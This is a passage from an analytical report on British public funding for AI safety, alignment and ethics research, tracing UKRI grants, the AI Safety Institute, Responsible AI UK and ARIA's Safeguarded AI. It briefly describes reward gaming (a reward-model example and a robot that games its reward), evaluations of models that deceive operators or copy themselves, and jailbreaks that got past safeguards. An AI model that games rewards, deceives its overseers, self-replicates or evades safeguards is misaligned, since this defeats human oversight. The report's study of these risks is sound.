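The 16 doctoral centres that UKRI announced in 2019 may explain much of this, since they were unusually large grants. If EPSRC included them, the £157 million already contains the centres at King's and Bath, and adding their budgets would count them twice. The same report lists £300 million for data science and AI research, which almost certainly also overlaps with the 179 grants.

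The £33 million for TAS, which UKRI had announced but not yet awarded, equalled about a fifth of that portfolio. Safety was therefore more than a trivial part of British AI research, if the term includes the safety of autonomous cars and care robots.

The £59 million is a much smaller share of UKRI's whole investment in AI, about 6 per cent of the more than £1 billion that UKRI reported in early 2021. The percentage is rough because the two sums cover different years and the larger one is a round number. UKRI still described its AI portfolio as worth £1 billion in May 2024, in an announcement published by the University of Southampton (2024).

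Applications of AI often received more funding than all the research on its dangers. By May 2021, the government had promised £172 million over five years to a centre for AI and quantum computing in north-west England, and up to £100 million for centres that use AI to read medical images. It had also announced up to £79 million for three programmes to apply AI to engineering, urban planning and healthcare.

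### What the grants database contains

Programme totals can hide individual projects on other subjects. UKRI lists the projects it funds in a database called Gateway to Research, usually with a summary of each project's aims. A few web searches of those records for AI alignment, AI safety and existential risk found one project that began before November 2023 and was clearly about alignment. A full search of the database might find more.

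*Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a doctoral studentship at Oxford held by Charlie Griffin, who started in September 2023. UKRI's database gives no sum for it. Griffin studies what happens when designers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want. He gives the example of ChatGPT, which its developers trained with a reward model, a second system that had learned from people's judgements how to score answers. A chatbot trained this way may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

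One of Griffin's aims is to work out how much harm a given error in the reward can do. Suppose the grocery robot's reward model scores every possible delivery to within 0.1 of its real value to the designers, and the robot always chooses the delivery with the highest score. If the best delivery is worth 1, its score is at least 0.9. Whatever the robot chooses must score at least that much too, so its real value is at least

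0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A small error in the reward therefore reduces the value the designers get by at most 0.2. But if the robot scores 1 for scanning the door code and leaving the bag in the hedge, a delivery worth nothing, the error is 1. The same calculation then guarantees only a value of −1, which is useless.

Griffin also proposed to study ways to "softly optimise" an imperfect reward. The robot might, for example, choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the deliveries that an ordinary courier would make. Limiting the choice to a tenth of the deliveries can make any kind of delivery at most ten times as common, so if one ordinary delivery in 1,000 ends in the hedge, at most one in 100 of the robot's will. A robot that always chose the highest-scoring delivery would use the hedge every time if that scored even slightly better. However, the softer method also makes the robot pass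 up some of the best deliveries.

UKRI lists Griffin's studentship under a larger grant that began in September 2022, so part of the money for an alignment project was already committed by the end of that year, although the student had not started. A new subject can receive public money this way without any minister, official or grant panel choosing it.

Jazon Szabo was already working on alignment at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's and Imperial. In the centre's student profile, *Jazon Szabo*, he describes his whole PhD as being "on value alignment". He studies how AI agents might reason about values as people do, especially where many agents interact and norms govern what they may do. The table does not list his work separately but includes it in the centre's budget, which it assigns to assurance. The estimate of what he cost is based on UKRI's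 average contribution of £100,000 for each student in the programme.

The ARaISE fellowship was close to alignment research but not part of it. Its researchers wanted AI systems that keep learning while in use and still come with mathematical guarantees of performance. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, they found that for many problems a system's accuracy is a poor guide to its stability. For example, two vision models could recognise pedestrians equally often in tests, but only one might fail when a few pixels changed. The researchers also described "stealth attacks", in which someone alters the network itself instead of the images it receives. Another major objective, according to the same record, was to remove barriers to the adoption of AI.

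A search can also easily inflate the total by counting the same money twice, as with ARaISE. The database has one entry for the original award of £1,463,403 and another for the £1,301,722 that remained when the fellowship moved to King's College London in February 2022. Adding them gives £2.77 million, almost twice the original award.

### Why a search by keyword can mislead

An exact search for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "existential risk" would miss Griffin's project, the clearest alignment project found in the database. Its summary refers instead to misspecified rewards, reward gaming and Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines aim for it). Other researchers may have used terms such as "preference learning" or "human oversight", and some older proposals were probably written before "alignment" was a common name for the subject.

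A researcher's topic can also change after the award. A doctoral student may apply to work on machine learning in general and choose alignment a year later, and nobody has to update the record. Grants to whole institutions are even harder to search. UKRI's record of additional money for the Turing Institute in 2021–22 mentions national AI programmes and the public conversation about algorithms, but does not break down the money by subject.

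Searches return irrelevant projects too. The University of Oxford's *Democratising Safe and Robust AI through Public Challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning*, which describes Gal's fellowship, uses "AI safety" for methods that identify when a system is guessing. Michael Wooldridge's £3,625,312 fellowship at Oxford includes research on "catastrophic collapses in global markets", known as flash crashes, to which automated trading can contribute. This is arguably research on a danger of AI, but it has little to do with systems that resist human control. A search for work on extreme risks also returns *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a Cambridge project that a private charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for.

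### Narrow and broad totals

Counting only alignment research gives about £0.1 million by the end of 2022, for Szabo, or £0.2 million by November 2023 if Griffin's studentship cost about the same. Adding robustness and assurance raises the 2022 figure to

£36.5 million + £4.5 million = £41 million,

with Szabo's share already inside the assurance money. Adding ethics gives the full £59 million. The broad count of £41 million is therefore about 400 times the narrow one.

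That ratio depends heavily on how individual grants are classified, because the narrow total is so small. One could argue that the TAS node on verifiability was doing alignment research, since it studied how to describe what a system should do. Including its £3 million in the narrow total would multiply that total by about 30 and leave the broad total unchanged.

Undiscovered grants could also change the ratio, but it would take many to change it much. For alignment to reach a tenth of the £41 million, public funders would need to have paid for about 40 doctoral students at £100,000 each, or eight research grants of £500,000. Eight grants of that size would probably have been noticed in such a small field. Forty students spread across British universities would be easier to overlook, but I would be surprised if there were that many.

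Published counts of worldwide spending also depend on definitions. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted spending by organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machines much more intelligent than people. It found $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and $6.56 million (about £5 million at the time) in 2016. The TAS programme alone later cost British taxpayers roughly £8 million a year, but AI Impacts would not have counted most of that, because it expressly excluded mainstream work on verification and control. It also found that most of the money for technical safety research at universities came through the Future of Life Institute, which is consistent with the small amount of public money visible in Britain.

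*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 post updated in January 2025, estimated that universities contributed between $220,000 and $64 million a year beyond the grants they received from the main philanthropic funders, with a cautious best guess of about $1 million. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on what is counted. For Britain, the post described UKRI's general research budget and the second round of doctoral centres but identified no public grant for alignment. In the United States, it identified a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from the private funder Open Philanthropy.

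## The 2023 change of policy and the funders it created

In March 2023 the government planned to monitor the risk of catastrophe from general AI, much as it had planned in its 2021 strategy. By November it was funding its own research team to study that risk and other dangers from the most advanced systems. Ministers set up the team inside a government department rather than through a research council programme. The councils spent their own new money that year mostly on subjects they already funded.

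### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, proposed a central team to track risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risk from general AI. It also said that supporting innovation meant tolerating some risk. In the foreword, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, listed recent spending, including £900 million for computing, but none of it was specifically for research on catastrophic risk.

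On 24 April Donelan and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of data and can then do many kinds of task. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* was largely about using these models. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials within six months. Safety was one of the aims, partly because businesses and the public would need to trust the models before adopting them.

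The priorities had changed by 18 June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. It wanted him to concentrate on safety research before an international summit that autumn, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth would have the same kind of delegated authority as the head of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

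In September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most advanced systems. On 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). As Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, AISI took over the safety research, while the department kept the work on finding public sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's capabilities. The £100 million should therefore not all be counted as safety research. Even so, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers cited it as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

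Rapid progress in AI models seems to have been the main reason for the change. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who then signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), an official also credited advice from the AI Council and other experts. At the same hearing Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety since the white paper. But he described safety as "a necessary precondition to innovation", which is close to how UKRI had justified the TAS programme.

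### A research team in Whitehall

When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October. Combined years of experience can make a small team look stronger than it is, but the headcount also grew quickly. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May.

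EPSRC could not easily have assembled this team, because it funds research through grants to universities, for people who hold suitable posts there. Hogarth recruited researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at American non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. He also brought in outside partners, including ARC Evals, which had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The government could not match AI companies' salaries, but the taskforce wrote in a progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that it could "compete on mission".

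Earlier public funding contributed some of the taskforce's expertise. Yarin Gal, whose Turing AI Fellowship was on safe and robust AI, became its research director and kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, who led a group at Cambridge working partly on alignment, helped plan the research before the summit.

Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. The unit could therefore choose a subject and assign its own staff to it without writing a call for proposals or waiting for peer reviewers. The Haldane principle did not prevent this, because there were no research proposals to judge.

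This speed meant that fewer outsiders could question what the unit chose to study. In the same year the government disbanded the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Camrose told the peers that the members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings were too slow for AI. When a bishop on the committee asked whether AISI had any ethicists, Camrose did not know. An official added that it would need them, particularly on whether AI "aligns with our values".

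Camrose said AISI's budget would be about £65 million a year until the end of the decade, or £400 million in total, provided it kept showing its value. The money would pay for staff, outside experts, computing and secure premises. One year's budget was slightly more than the £59 million that public funders had committed over the previous decade to the main programmes on the dangers of AI.

### Testing what a model can do

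AISI's main method was the evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities and safeguards. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, gave the Lords committee two reasons for running these tests inside government: companies tested their own models to no common standard, and some tests needed very sensitive national security knowledge.

The first evaluations were to cover four areas:

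- help that a model could give to people planning cyber-attacks, biological or chemical attacks, or large disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy
- the strength of the safeguards that stop people misusing a model
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The last of these is the closest to alignment. Public funders had paid for very little research on it before 2023, and AISI listed it alongside bias and cybercrime.

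An assurance case covers one stated use, but an evaluator of a general-purpose model has no list of uses to work from, so she looks for dangerous things the model can do. Even if she finds none, the model may still be dangerous. AISI said from the beginning that it would not declare any system "safe" or decide which models companies could release.

Evaluators can easily underestimate a model. Suppose it breaks into a test network on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can try 20 times will get in at least once with a probability of

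1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A better prompt or extra software tools might also raise the chance of success on each attempt. AISI made this gap between measured and real abilities one of its first research topics.

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests run in April on publicly available models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), some models could provide knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good, and even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. By then AISI had also tested at least one frontier model before its release. It was not a regulator, so it needed companies' consent for this. It gave away its testing software, Inspect, so that universities and companies could run similar tests.

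### Responsible AI UK

Four days before Hogarth's appointment, UKRI announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, the largest item in its £54 million package for "trustworthy and secure" AI. Ramchurn, who led the TAS hub at Southampton, would also lead this consortium. "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity," he said in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023). That week the government was also backing Hogarth's programme, which it would soon ask to investigate that threat.

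UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* shows where the rest of the package went. £13 million went to projects using AI to help Britain reach its climate targets, for example by choosing better varieties of miscanthus, a grass grown for fuel. Another £8 million paid for two Oxford fellowships, one on a mathematical approach to machine learning with uses in drug and food design, and the other on medical imaging, including the ethics of using AI for it. The last £2 million paid for 42 feasibility studies on tools that businesses could use to assess AI. Only about £33 million of the £54 million was mainly for making AI responsible or trustworthy.

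Ramchurn thought technical testing was only part of the problem. In The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, he explained that a system can pass every test in a closed setting and still lose people's trust, perhaps because it uses their personal data in ways they dislike. The consortium therefore included many disciplines. *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (King's College London, 2023) names Kate Devlin, from the digital humanities department, as the leader of King's share of the work, alongside colleagues from informatics, immunology and surgery.

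The two organisations differed in most respects:

| | The taskforce, later AISI | Responsible AI UK |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | To avoid surprises from the most advanced AI | To make AI responsible and trustworthy in use |
| Main method | Its own staff test models and do research | Grants, fellowships, training and advice on policy |
| Public money | £100m at first, then about £65m a year | £31m over four years |
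| Who chose the work | The chair and staff, answering to ministers | UKRI chose the consortium, which funds projects |
| Speed | From one researcher to 23 in about eight months | Eleven months from launch to its largest projects |

Responsible AI UK cost about £7.75 million a year, roughly as much as the TAS programme had. AISI's annual budget was more than eight times larger. Ministers had made long-term AI risk a priority without taking money from AI ethics, which suggests that competition from ethics research does not fully explain the earlier neglect of long-term risk.

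In May 2024 Responsible AI UK announced its largest projects, under the heading of £12 million to address rapid advances in AI. Most of this was not new money. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives £10.5 million for three projects, which came out of the original £31 million, and £1.4 million for two smaller ones:

£10.5 million + £0.75 million + £0.65 million = £11.9 million.

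Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads a project on AI in law enforcement. She is concerned that police may feed one uncertain result into another decision. If three AI tools are each right nine times in ten, for example, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only

0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent

of the time. A court that sees the final answer may not know about the earlier steps. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London studies the limits of large language models in medicine and law, where judges were already allowed to use them to summarise cases. At Glasgow, Simone Stumpf is building tools that let people without a background in AI check systems for bias and invented facts.

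The smaller grants paid for work on public attitudes to AI and on ways to encourage companies to adopt it responsibly. The research councils had taken up large language models within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, though mainly as products that hospitals, courts and companies were adopting too quickly. None of the five projects was about systems that might escape human control.

AISI planned to draw on Responsible AI UK and the arts and humanities programme when it evaluated effects on society, and Ramchurn's consortium was developing research to support AISI.

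### AISI as a funder of universities

AISI soon started to give grants itself. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns how society can withstand AI's effects, such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks. Carter's *UK Putting £8.5M Into Research That Helps Protect Society From AI Risks* reports that AISI would run the programme with UKRI and the Turing Institute, under Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin's centre had relied heavily on private donors in the 2010s.

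UKRI's experience of running competitions was useful, but AISI, whose whole purpose was AI safety, chose the theme. The programme was otherwise much like the directed programme that funded TAS. Proposals on the dangers of advanced AI no longer had to compete with proposals on air pollution or plant disease for money from a general fund.

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. It started with £15 million from a group of funders that included UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Some of that money came from companies and from abroad, so the total is not directly comparable with the roughly £0.1 million of British public money that can be traced to alignment before 2023. University researchers could now apply to a public body that had explicitly asked for alignment proposals.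 Cotton-Barratt had suggested government support for such research nine years earlier.

### Safeguarded AI and the return of proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which was only a plan in 2021, became another funder. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme applies formal verification to more capable systems than the convoy agents and robots of the 2010s. ARIA is separate from UKRI, and its programme directors have wide freedom to choose subjects and teams. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, also advised ministers on setting up the taskforce and represented Sunak in preparations for the Bletchley summit.

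The programme's researchers want to combine a mathematical model of the world that includes uncertainty, a specification of what must not happen in it, and a proof that a particular controller meets the specification. An AI system might eventually write all three. People would not have to trust that system, as long as a much simpler program could check its proof.

One project in ARIA's *Funded projects*, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, is on a kind of proof called a supermartingale certificate. It can be illustrated with the grocery robot on a crowded pavement. Suppose that each second it either gets jostled one step towards the road, with probability 0.2, or moves one step away, with probability 0.8. The certificate gives every position a danger score. For a robot *k* steps from the road, let the score be (1/4)ᵏ, so that it equals 1 in the road itself. The average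 score a second later is

0.2 × (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.8 × (1/4)ᵏ⁺¹ = (0.8 + 0.2) × (1/4)ᵏ = (1/4)ᵏ.

The score never rises on average, wherever the robot is. The chance that the robot ever reaches the road therefore cannot be more than its starting score, because otherwise the average would have to go up. A robot that starts five steps away has a score of

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024,

so it has less than one chance in 1,000 of ever entering the road. Finding a suitable score for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one takes a short calculation. That is why an untrusted AI could do the first job and a small, trusted program the second.

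The proof is only as reliable as its model of the pavement. If people actually jostle the robot towards the road with probability 0.3, the chance that it ends up there is about 1 in 69. Kamali and colleagues had the same problem with their convoys. A better notation for uncertainty lets researchers state such assumptions openly, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct.

Safeguarded AI also has direct links to the earlier programmes. Radu Calinescu of the University of York, who led the TAS node on resilience, leads one of its projects, on modelling and verifying uncertain systems. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on certifying AI agents. But ARIA also funded people whom EPSRC's rules would have excluded, including two independent researchers, and a project on the mathematical theory of AI safety led by Vanessa Kosoy at a non-profit. Britain's strong verification field and the smaller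 alignment field now had a common funder.

By late 2026 the programme's stated goal was to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and its open funding was for cybersecurity. If this works, AI will write proofs that protect systems such as power grids. That would limit the damage a human or AI attacker could do, but it would not by itself make the AI's own aims safe.

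### Security and the 2026 budget

In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute to stress dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Ministers also pushed the Turing Institute towards defence and security that year. AISI's work had always included evaluations of loss of control, and the Alignment Project began after the change of name, so research on alignment continued alongside the focus on security.

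In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI under a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, the AISI web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed AISI in the abolished department.

On 23 October 2026, five days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI. It had become more worried about AI after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the annual rate that Camrose gave in 2023, £120 million would run AISI for

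120 ÷ 65 ≈ 1.8 years,

but it is unclear how many years the new money is meant to cover. Another £100 million in the same package will set up a biosecurity laboratory that looks for biological threats with the help of AI. Some of those threats may come from people who misuse AI, but the lab's AI is mainly a tool for defence, so most of its budget does not belong in a count of research on AI risk.

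## Why the money went to assurance and ethics

Ministers found £100 million for a taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release, so a shortage of money does not explain why British public funders had spent so little on alignment. By then the funders had committed about £59 million to research on the dangers of AI, nearly all of it for assurance, ethics and robustness. This pattern has five main explanations. Several could be true at once, so it helps to ask what the record would look like if each were the main cause.

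| Explanation | Why the money went where it did | What to expect if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Ministers wanted an AI industry, and paid for research on risk that would help people sell and use AI | Funders justify even ethics research by growth, and growth wins when it conflicts with caution |
| Existing strengths | Britain already had good roboticists and safety engineers | Other kinds of AI risk research in which Britain was strong also get money |
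| Public trust | Disputes such as the one over GM crops taught officials to win people over early | Countries without such disputes fund different research |
| Remoteness | Advisers thought general AI was too far off to need research | Spending changes when people expect it sooner |
| Academic choice | Established academics shaped the calls and judged the bids | Funders with different judges pick different subjects |

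### Growth

Wendy Hall told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2023 that her 2017 review was "charged deliberately with driving economic growth". She said that people at the time were talking about AI taking everyone's jobs, and that she thought Britain could use AI to create jobs.

An essay on Britain in AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection on industrial policy, finds the same purpose in government strategies from 2016 onwards. In that account, ministers mainly wanted to grow the AI sector, and they measured success by start-ups and private investment. They wanted to promote AI adoption and gave little thought to what sort of AI people should build. Assurance fits this aim because it helps companies sell AI, whereas alignment research had no customers.

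UKRI also gave a growth rationale for funding ethics research, even though much of that research concerns what companies should not do. In *£8.5 million programme to transform AI ethics and regulation*, its announcement of the arts and humanities programme, UKRI wrote that it was "vital to build trust to ensure the AI industry can thrive".

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because British funders justify almost everything by growth. Suppose that 95 per cent of announcements would mention growth if it had decided the matter, and 80 per cent would mention it anyway. Finding a mention then multiplies the odds in favour of the growth explanation by only

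0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

The percentages are guesses, but the second is surely high. The news site DIGIT reported that the government hoped a later programme of AI safety grants would also "spark long-term growth". UKRI still presents AI as a growth sector in its latest AI strategy.

Cases where growth and caution conflicted are more informative. In 2018 peers wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI where safety was critical, and the government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development. The decision concerned regulation rather than grants, but it is what one would expect if ministers put growth first.

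The desire for growth does not explain the change in 2023, because ministers had wanted growth just as much in 2017 and 2021. They may have come to see safety as a way to achieve growth. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called the need for safe AI a "tailor-made golden opportunity" for Britain to lead. But Britain could have taken that opportunity two years earlier, when Ord and his colleagues asked for the money, so something else must have made it attractive in 2023.

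### Robotics and safety engineering

A research council that wants results within a few years has good reason to fund people who already know how to get them. EPSRC's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2011), a call for proposals with industrial partners, offered up to £6 million. The partnership later backed £16 million of projects, which suggests that enough researchers had projects to propose. The older safety engineering groups have continued to win funding since. According to the University of York, its doctoral centre on safety assurance has £8.05 million from EPSRC and will run until September 2032.

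British universities had much less to offer on large neural networks. The AI Now Institute essay cites a calculation that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it. DeepMind, which Google owns, therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the British share. Many of the people best able to study how such networks might go wrong worked outside universities and did not need EPSRC's money.

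Britain's strength in research on long-term risk weakens this explanation. In 2016 MPs had cited FHI and the Cambridge centre as world leaders, and public funders who simply backed national strengths would have backed this research too.

These groups were small, had private donors and employed many philosophers, whom an engineering council like EPSRC does not normally fund. That is a fair defence of EPSRC, but the Arts and Humanities Research Council does fund philosophers, and it spent its AI ethics money on research on systems that organisations were already adopting. Existing strengths explain the methods of British safety research, such as proofs about explicit models, better than they explain which dangers it studied.

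### Public trust

The New Forest group and the founders of the TAS hub both cited the dispute over GM crops as an influence. At the hub's launch, described in the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), Ramchurn said that autonomous systems would "increasingly test our trust". His examples were a self-driving car on the school run and a virus-tracing app. Ministers were also aware of public feeling. They called AI "a complicated and emotive subject" in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a later reply written after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun.

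Fear of a public backlash could explain why funders neglected long-term risk as well as why they supported ethics research. A funder who believes that public alarm ruined the prospects of GM crops in Britain may not want to fund research that starts from the possibility that AI will kill everyone. The New Forest group had already complained of fear-mongering about robots. No official seems to have given this as a reason for refusing a grant, but an official who thought this way would probably not have written it down.

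Judging by the budgets, trust seems to have influenced what funders wrote more than what they spent. EPSRC and the social science council spent less than £100,000 on the framework for responsible innovation, and EPSRC then rarely used it to judge proposals. When funders spent more, as on the TAS hub and the arts and humanities programme, they usually treated trust as a means to growth. The Turing Institute's 2019 guide for public servants is one of the few pieces of ethics work with no obvious commercial purpose.

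### How remote general AI seemed

Advisers who thought general AI was a long way off had a good case for funding assurance and ethics. In 2017 researchers could test automated cars and biased algorithms, both of which could already hurt people. They had no system more capable than people to test, and methods designed for an imagined one might not suit the systems engineers eventually built.

Jennings was not unusual in Britain in dismissing the danger of out-of-control AI in 2016. Blair and Hague wrote that neural networks had been out of favour until about 2013, "particularly in the UK", and that many people had been very dismissive of progress towards general AI. They compared British AI experts with the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to understanding life gave way to molecular biology. One academic who knew the AI Council's work was harsher in the essay by Chalmers that Muffett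 reposted, saying, "On some level, these people still don't believe AI is real."

But remoteness justifies a small budget for alignment more easily than almost none. Suppose that advisers had divided the £59 million according to how likely they thought each danger was to matter within the life of the research. The roughly £0.1 million that can be traced to alignment would then imply a probability of

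0.1 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.0017,

or about one in 600. Hardly anyone who had seen the surveys of AI researchers that Cotton-Barratt cited could have defended a number that low. Funders do not really divide money this way, of course. A subject that nobody thinks urgent may get nothing at all, because it never becomes anyone's first choice for a programme.

If beliefs about timing were the main cause, spending should have changed when those beliefs did, and in 2023 it changed very fast. Blair and Hague estimated that the government was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on all kinds of AI. Ministers planned to spend £65 million a year on AISI, between a fifth and a third of that amount.

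At the hearing in February, Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Council had urged the government to invest in large language models. He worried that Britain would fall behind. Hall also wanted a British model, partly so that the NHS would not have to rely on foreign technology to analyse its data. By then, at least some of the government's academic and industry advisers thought language models were extremely important, but they were asking for more capability rather than more safety research. The £100 million that ministers announced in April was largely for that purpose.

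The MPs themselves brought up loss of control. In January, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had questioned Michael Osborne, the Oxford researcher who had also appeared in 2016, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. In February, Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, followed up on earlier evidence by asking about very clever algorithms that plan far ahead. Such a system, if told to cure climate change, might decide to get rid of all the cows, and people might not be able to switch it off.

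Microsoft's witness, Hugh Milward, replied that he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. Jen Gennai of Google was less worried than Fletcher because people set an AI system's objective and then build, test and monitor it. But the grocery robot's designers also set its objective, and that did not prevent the bag from ending up in the hedge.

Three months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, and in June ministers told Hogarth to concentrate on safety. When the government recognised that AI was powerful, it first spent money on capability. It made safety research the priority only after people whom ministers took seriously had said that AI might soon be dangerous.

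Not everyone was persuaded that long-term risk deserved more attention. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published at the end of that summer, said AI should not be seen as able to replace people "in all areas". The MPs accepted, however, that recent progress had made the debate about controlling AI "less theoretical", according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023). Spending on long-term risk rose mainly where the people in charge had changed their minds about it. The research councils had changed their views less than the prime minister had, and they put most of their new money for AI risk that year into responsible AI.

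### Academics as advisers and applicants

A few academics appear repeatedly in the history of this funding. Hall co-led the 2017 review, sat on the AI Council and joined the leadership of Responsible AI UK. According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, she was also a researcher on the TAS hub. Connected Places Catapult's *Meet the academic building trust in artificial intelligence* reports that Ramchurn, the hub's director, became chief executive of Responsible AI UK. Jennings spoke for the Royal Society in 2016, sat on the AI Council and later chaired EPSRC's review of the Turing Institute.

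People who advise on a field, help design its programmes and then bid for the money tend to see the field's future as more of the work they already do. This doesn't imply bad faith, and some overlap between these roles is normal in a small country.

Chalmers, in the essay that Muffett reposted, describes how this might have worked in 2023. He says the science department wanted to show that it was investing in its priority technologies, so it pressed UKRI to free up money. UKRI put together a £250 million fund from old budgets, but it struggled to find projects worth funding and turned to the universities. A group led by Southampton then came up with Responsible AI UK. Chalmers relies partly on anonymous insiders and is critical of the programme, so the details may be unfair. It is quite believable, though, that officials in a hurry would turn to a team that had just run a £33 million programme.

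If peer review had shut out long-term risk, funders with different judges should have supported it. The European Research Council, which also uses peer review, funded Bostrom's project at FHI, and the Leverhulme Trust paid for a centre at Cambridge. These awards suggest that at least some experts were willing to support the subject before 2023, although two awards are not many. AISI and ARIA now fund alignment, and their own staff have more say over what they support. But they began after opinion had changed, so their funding doesn't show whether different judges would have made a difference earlier.

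The TAS programme is some evidence against blaming academics alone. UKRI wanted research on responsibility but did not fund a responsibility node in 2020, so it rewrote the call and ran a second competition. Officials who cared about a subject could therefore keep calling for proposals until they received one they could fund. They never did this for alignment, which suggests they did not think it important enough.

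People inside the system also disagree about who had too much influence. In an article for UnHerd, Chalmers argued that the Turing Institute's leaders could play the government off against EPSRC, whose leaders wanted to avoid even appearing to respond to political pressure. In the slides for the talk *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a Cambridge insider instead blames "noisy side channels from government" for undermining the Institute's independence.

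### Hyperactive incrementalism

*A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025, *The Political Quarterly*) describes nearly a decade of British AI policy as "hyperactive incrementalism", meaning that successive governments launched ambitious plans but made only small, disconnected changes. Their short version for general readers, *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, traces this back to Theresa May's industrial strategy. Critch and Luke call the plans short-term, reactive and poorly evaluated, and think Britain gradually lost its advantage in AI because of these failings.

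Their main concerns are computing power, energy, data and skills, but their argument may also help to explain the funding of research on AI risk. In the essay that Muffett reposted, Chalmers counts seven different sets of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023, or about one every

132 months ÷ 7 ≈ 19 months.

A student would have seen two or three of them during a four-year doctorate. An official who has to launch something new that often will prefer a proposal that is nearly ready, as TAS was, to a field that still needs time to grow, as alignment did.

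Ministers' plans changed much more often than the research did. TAS grew out of fields that EPSRC had funded since 2011 or earlier, and the people who ran it went on to run its successor. These changes in plans may even have protected established researchers, who could describe the same work in the language of whichever strategy was current.

### The United States and Europe

If British institutions or history explain the pattern, other countries should have spent differently. The United States is a useful comparison because its farmers and shoppers accepted GM crops with far less protest, and it has large government laboratories and a powerful defence research agency.

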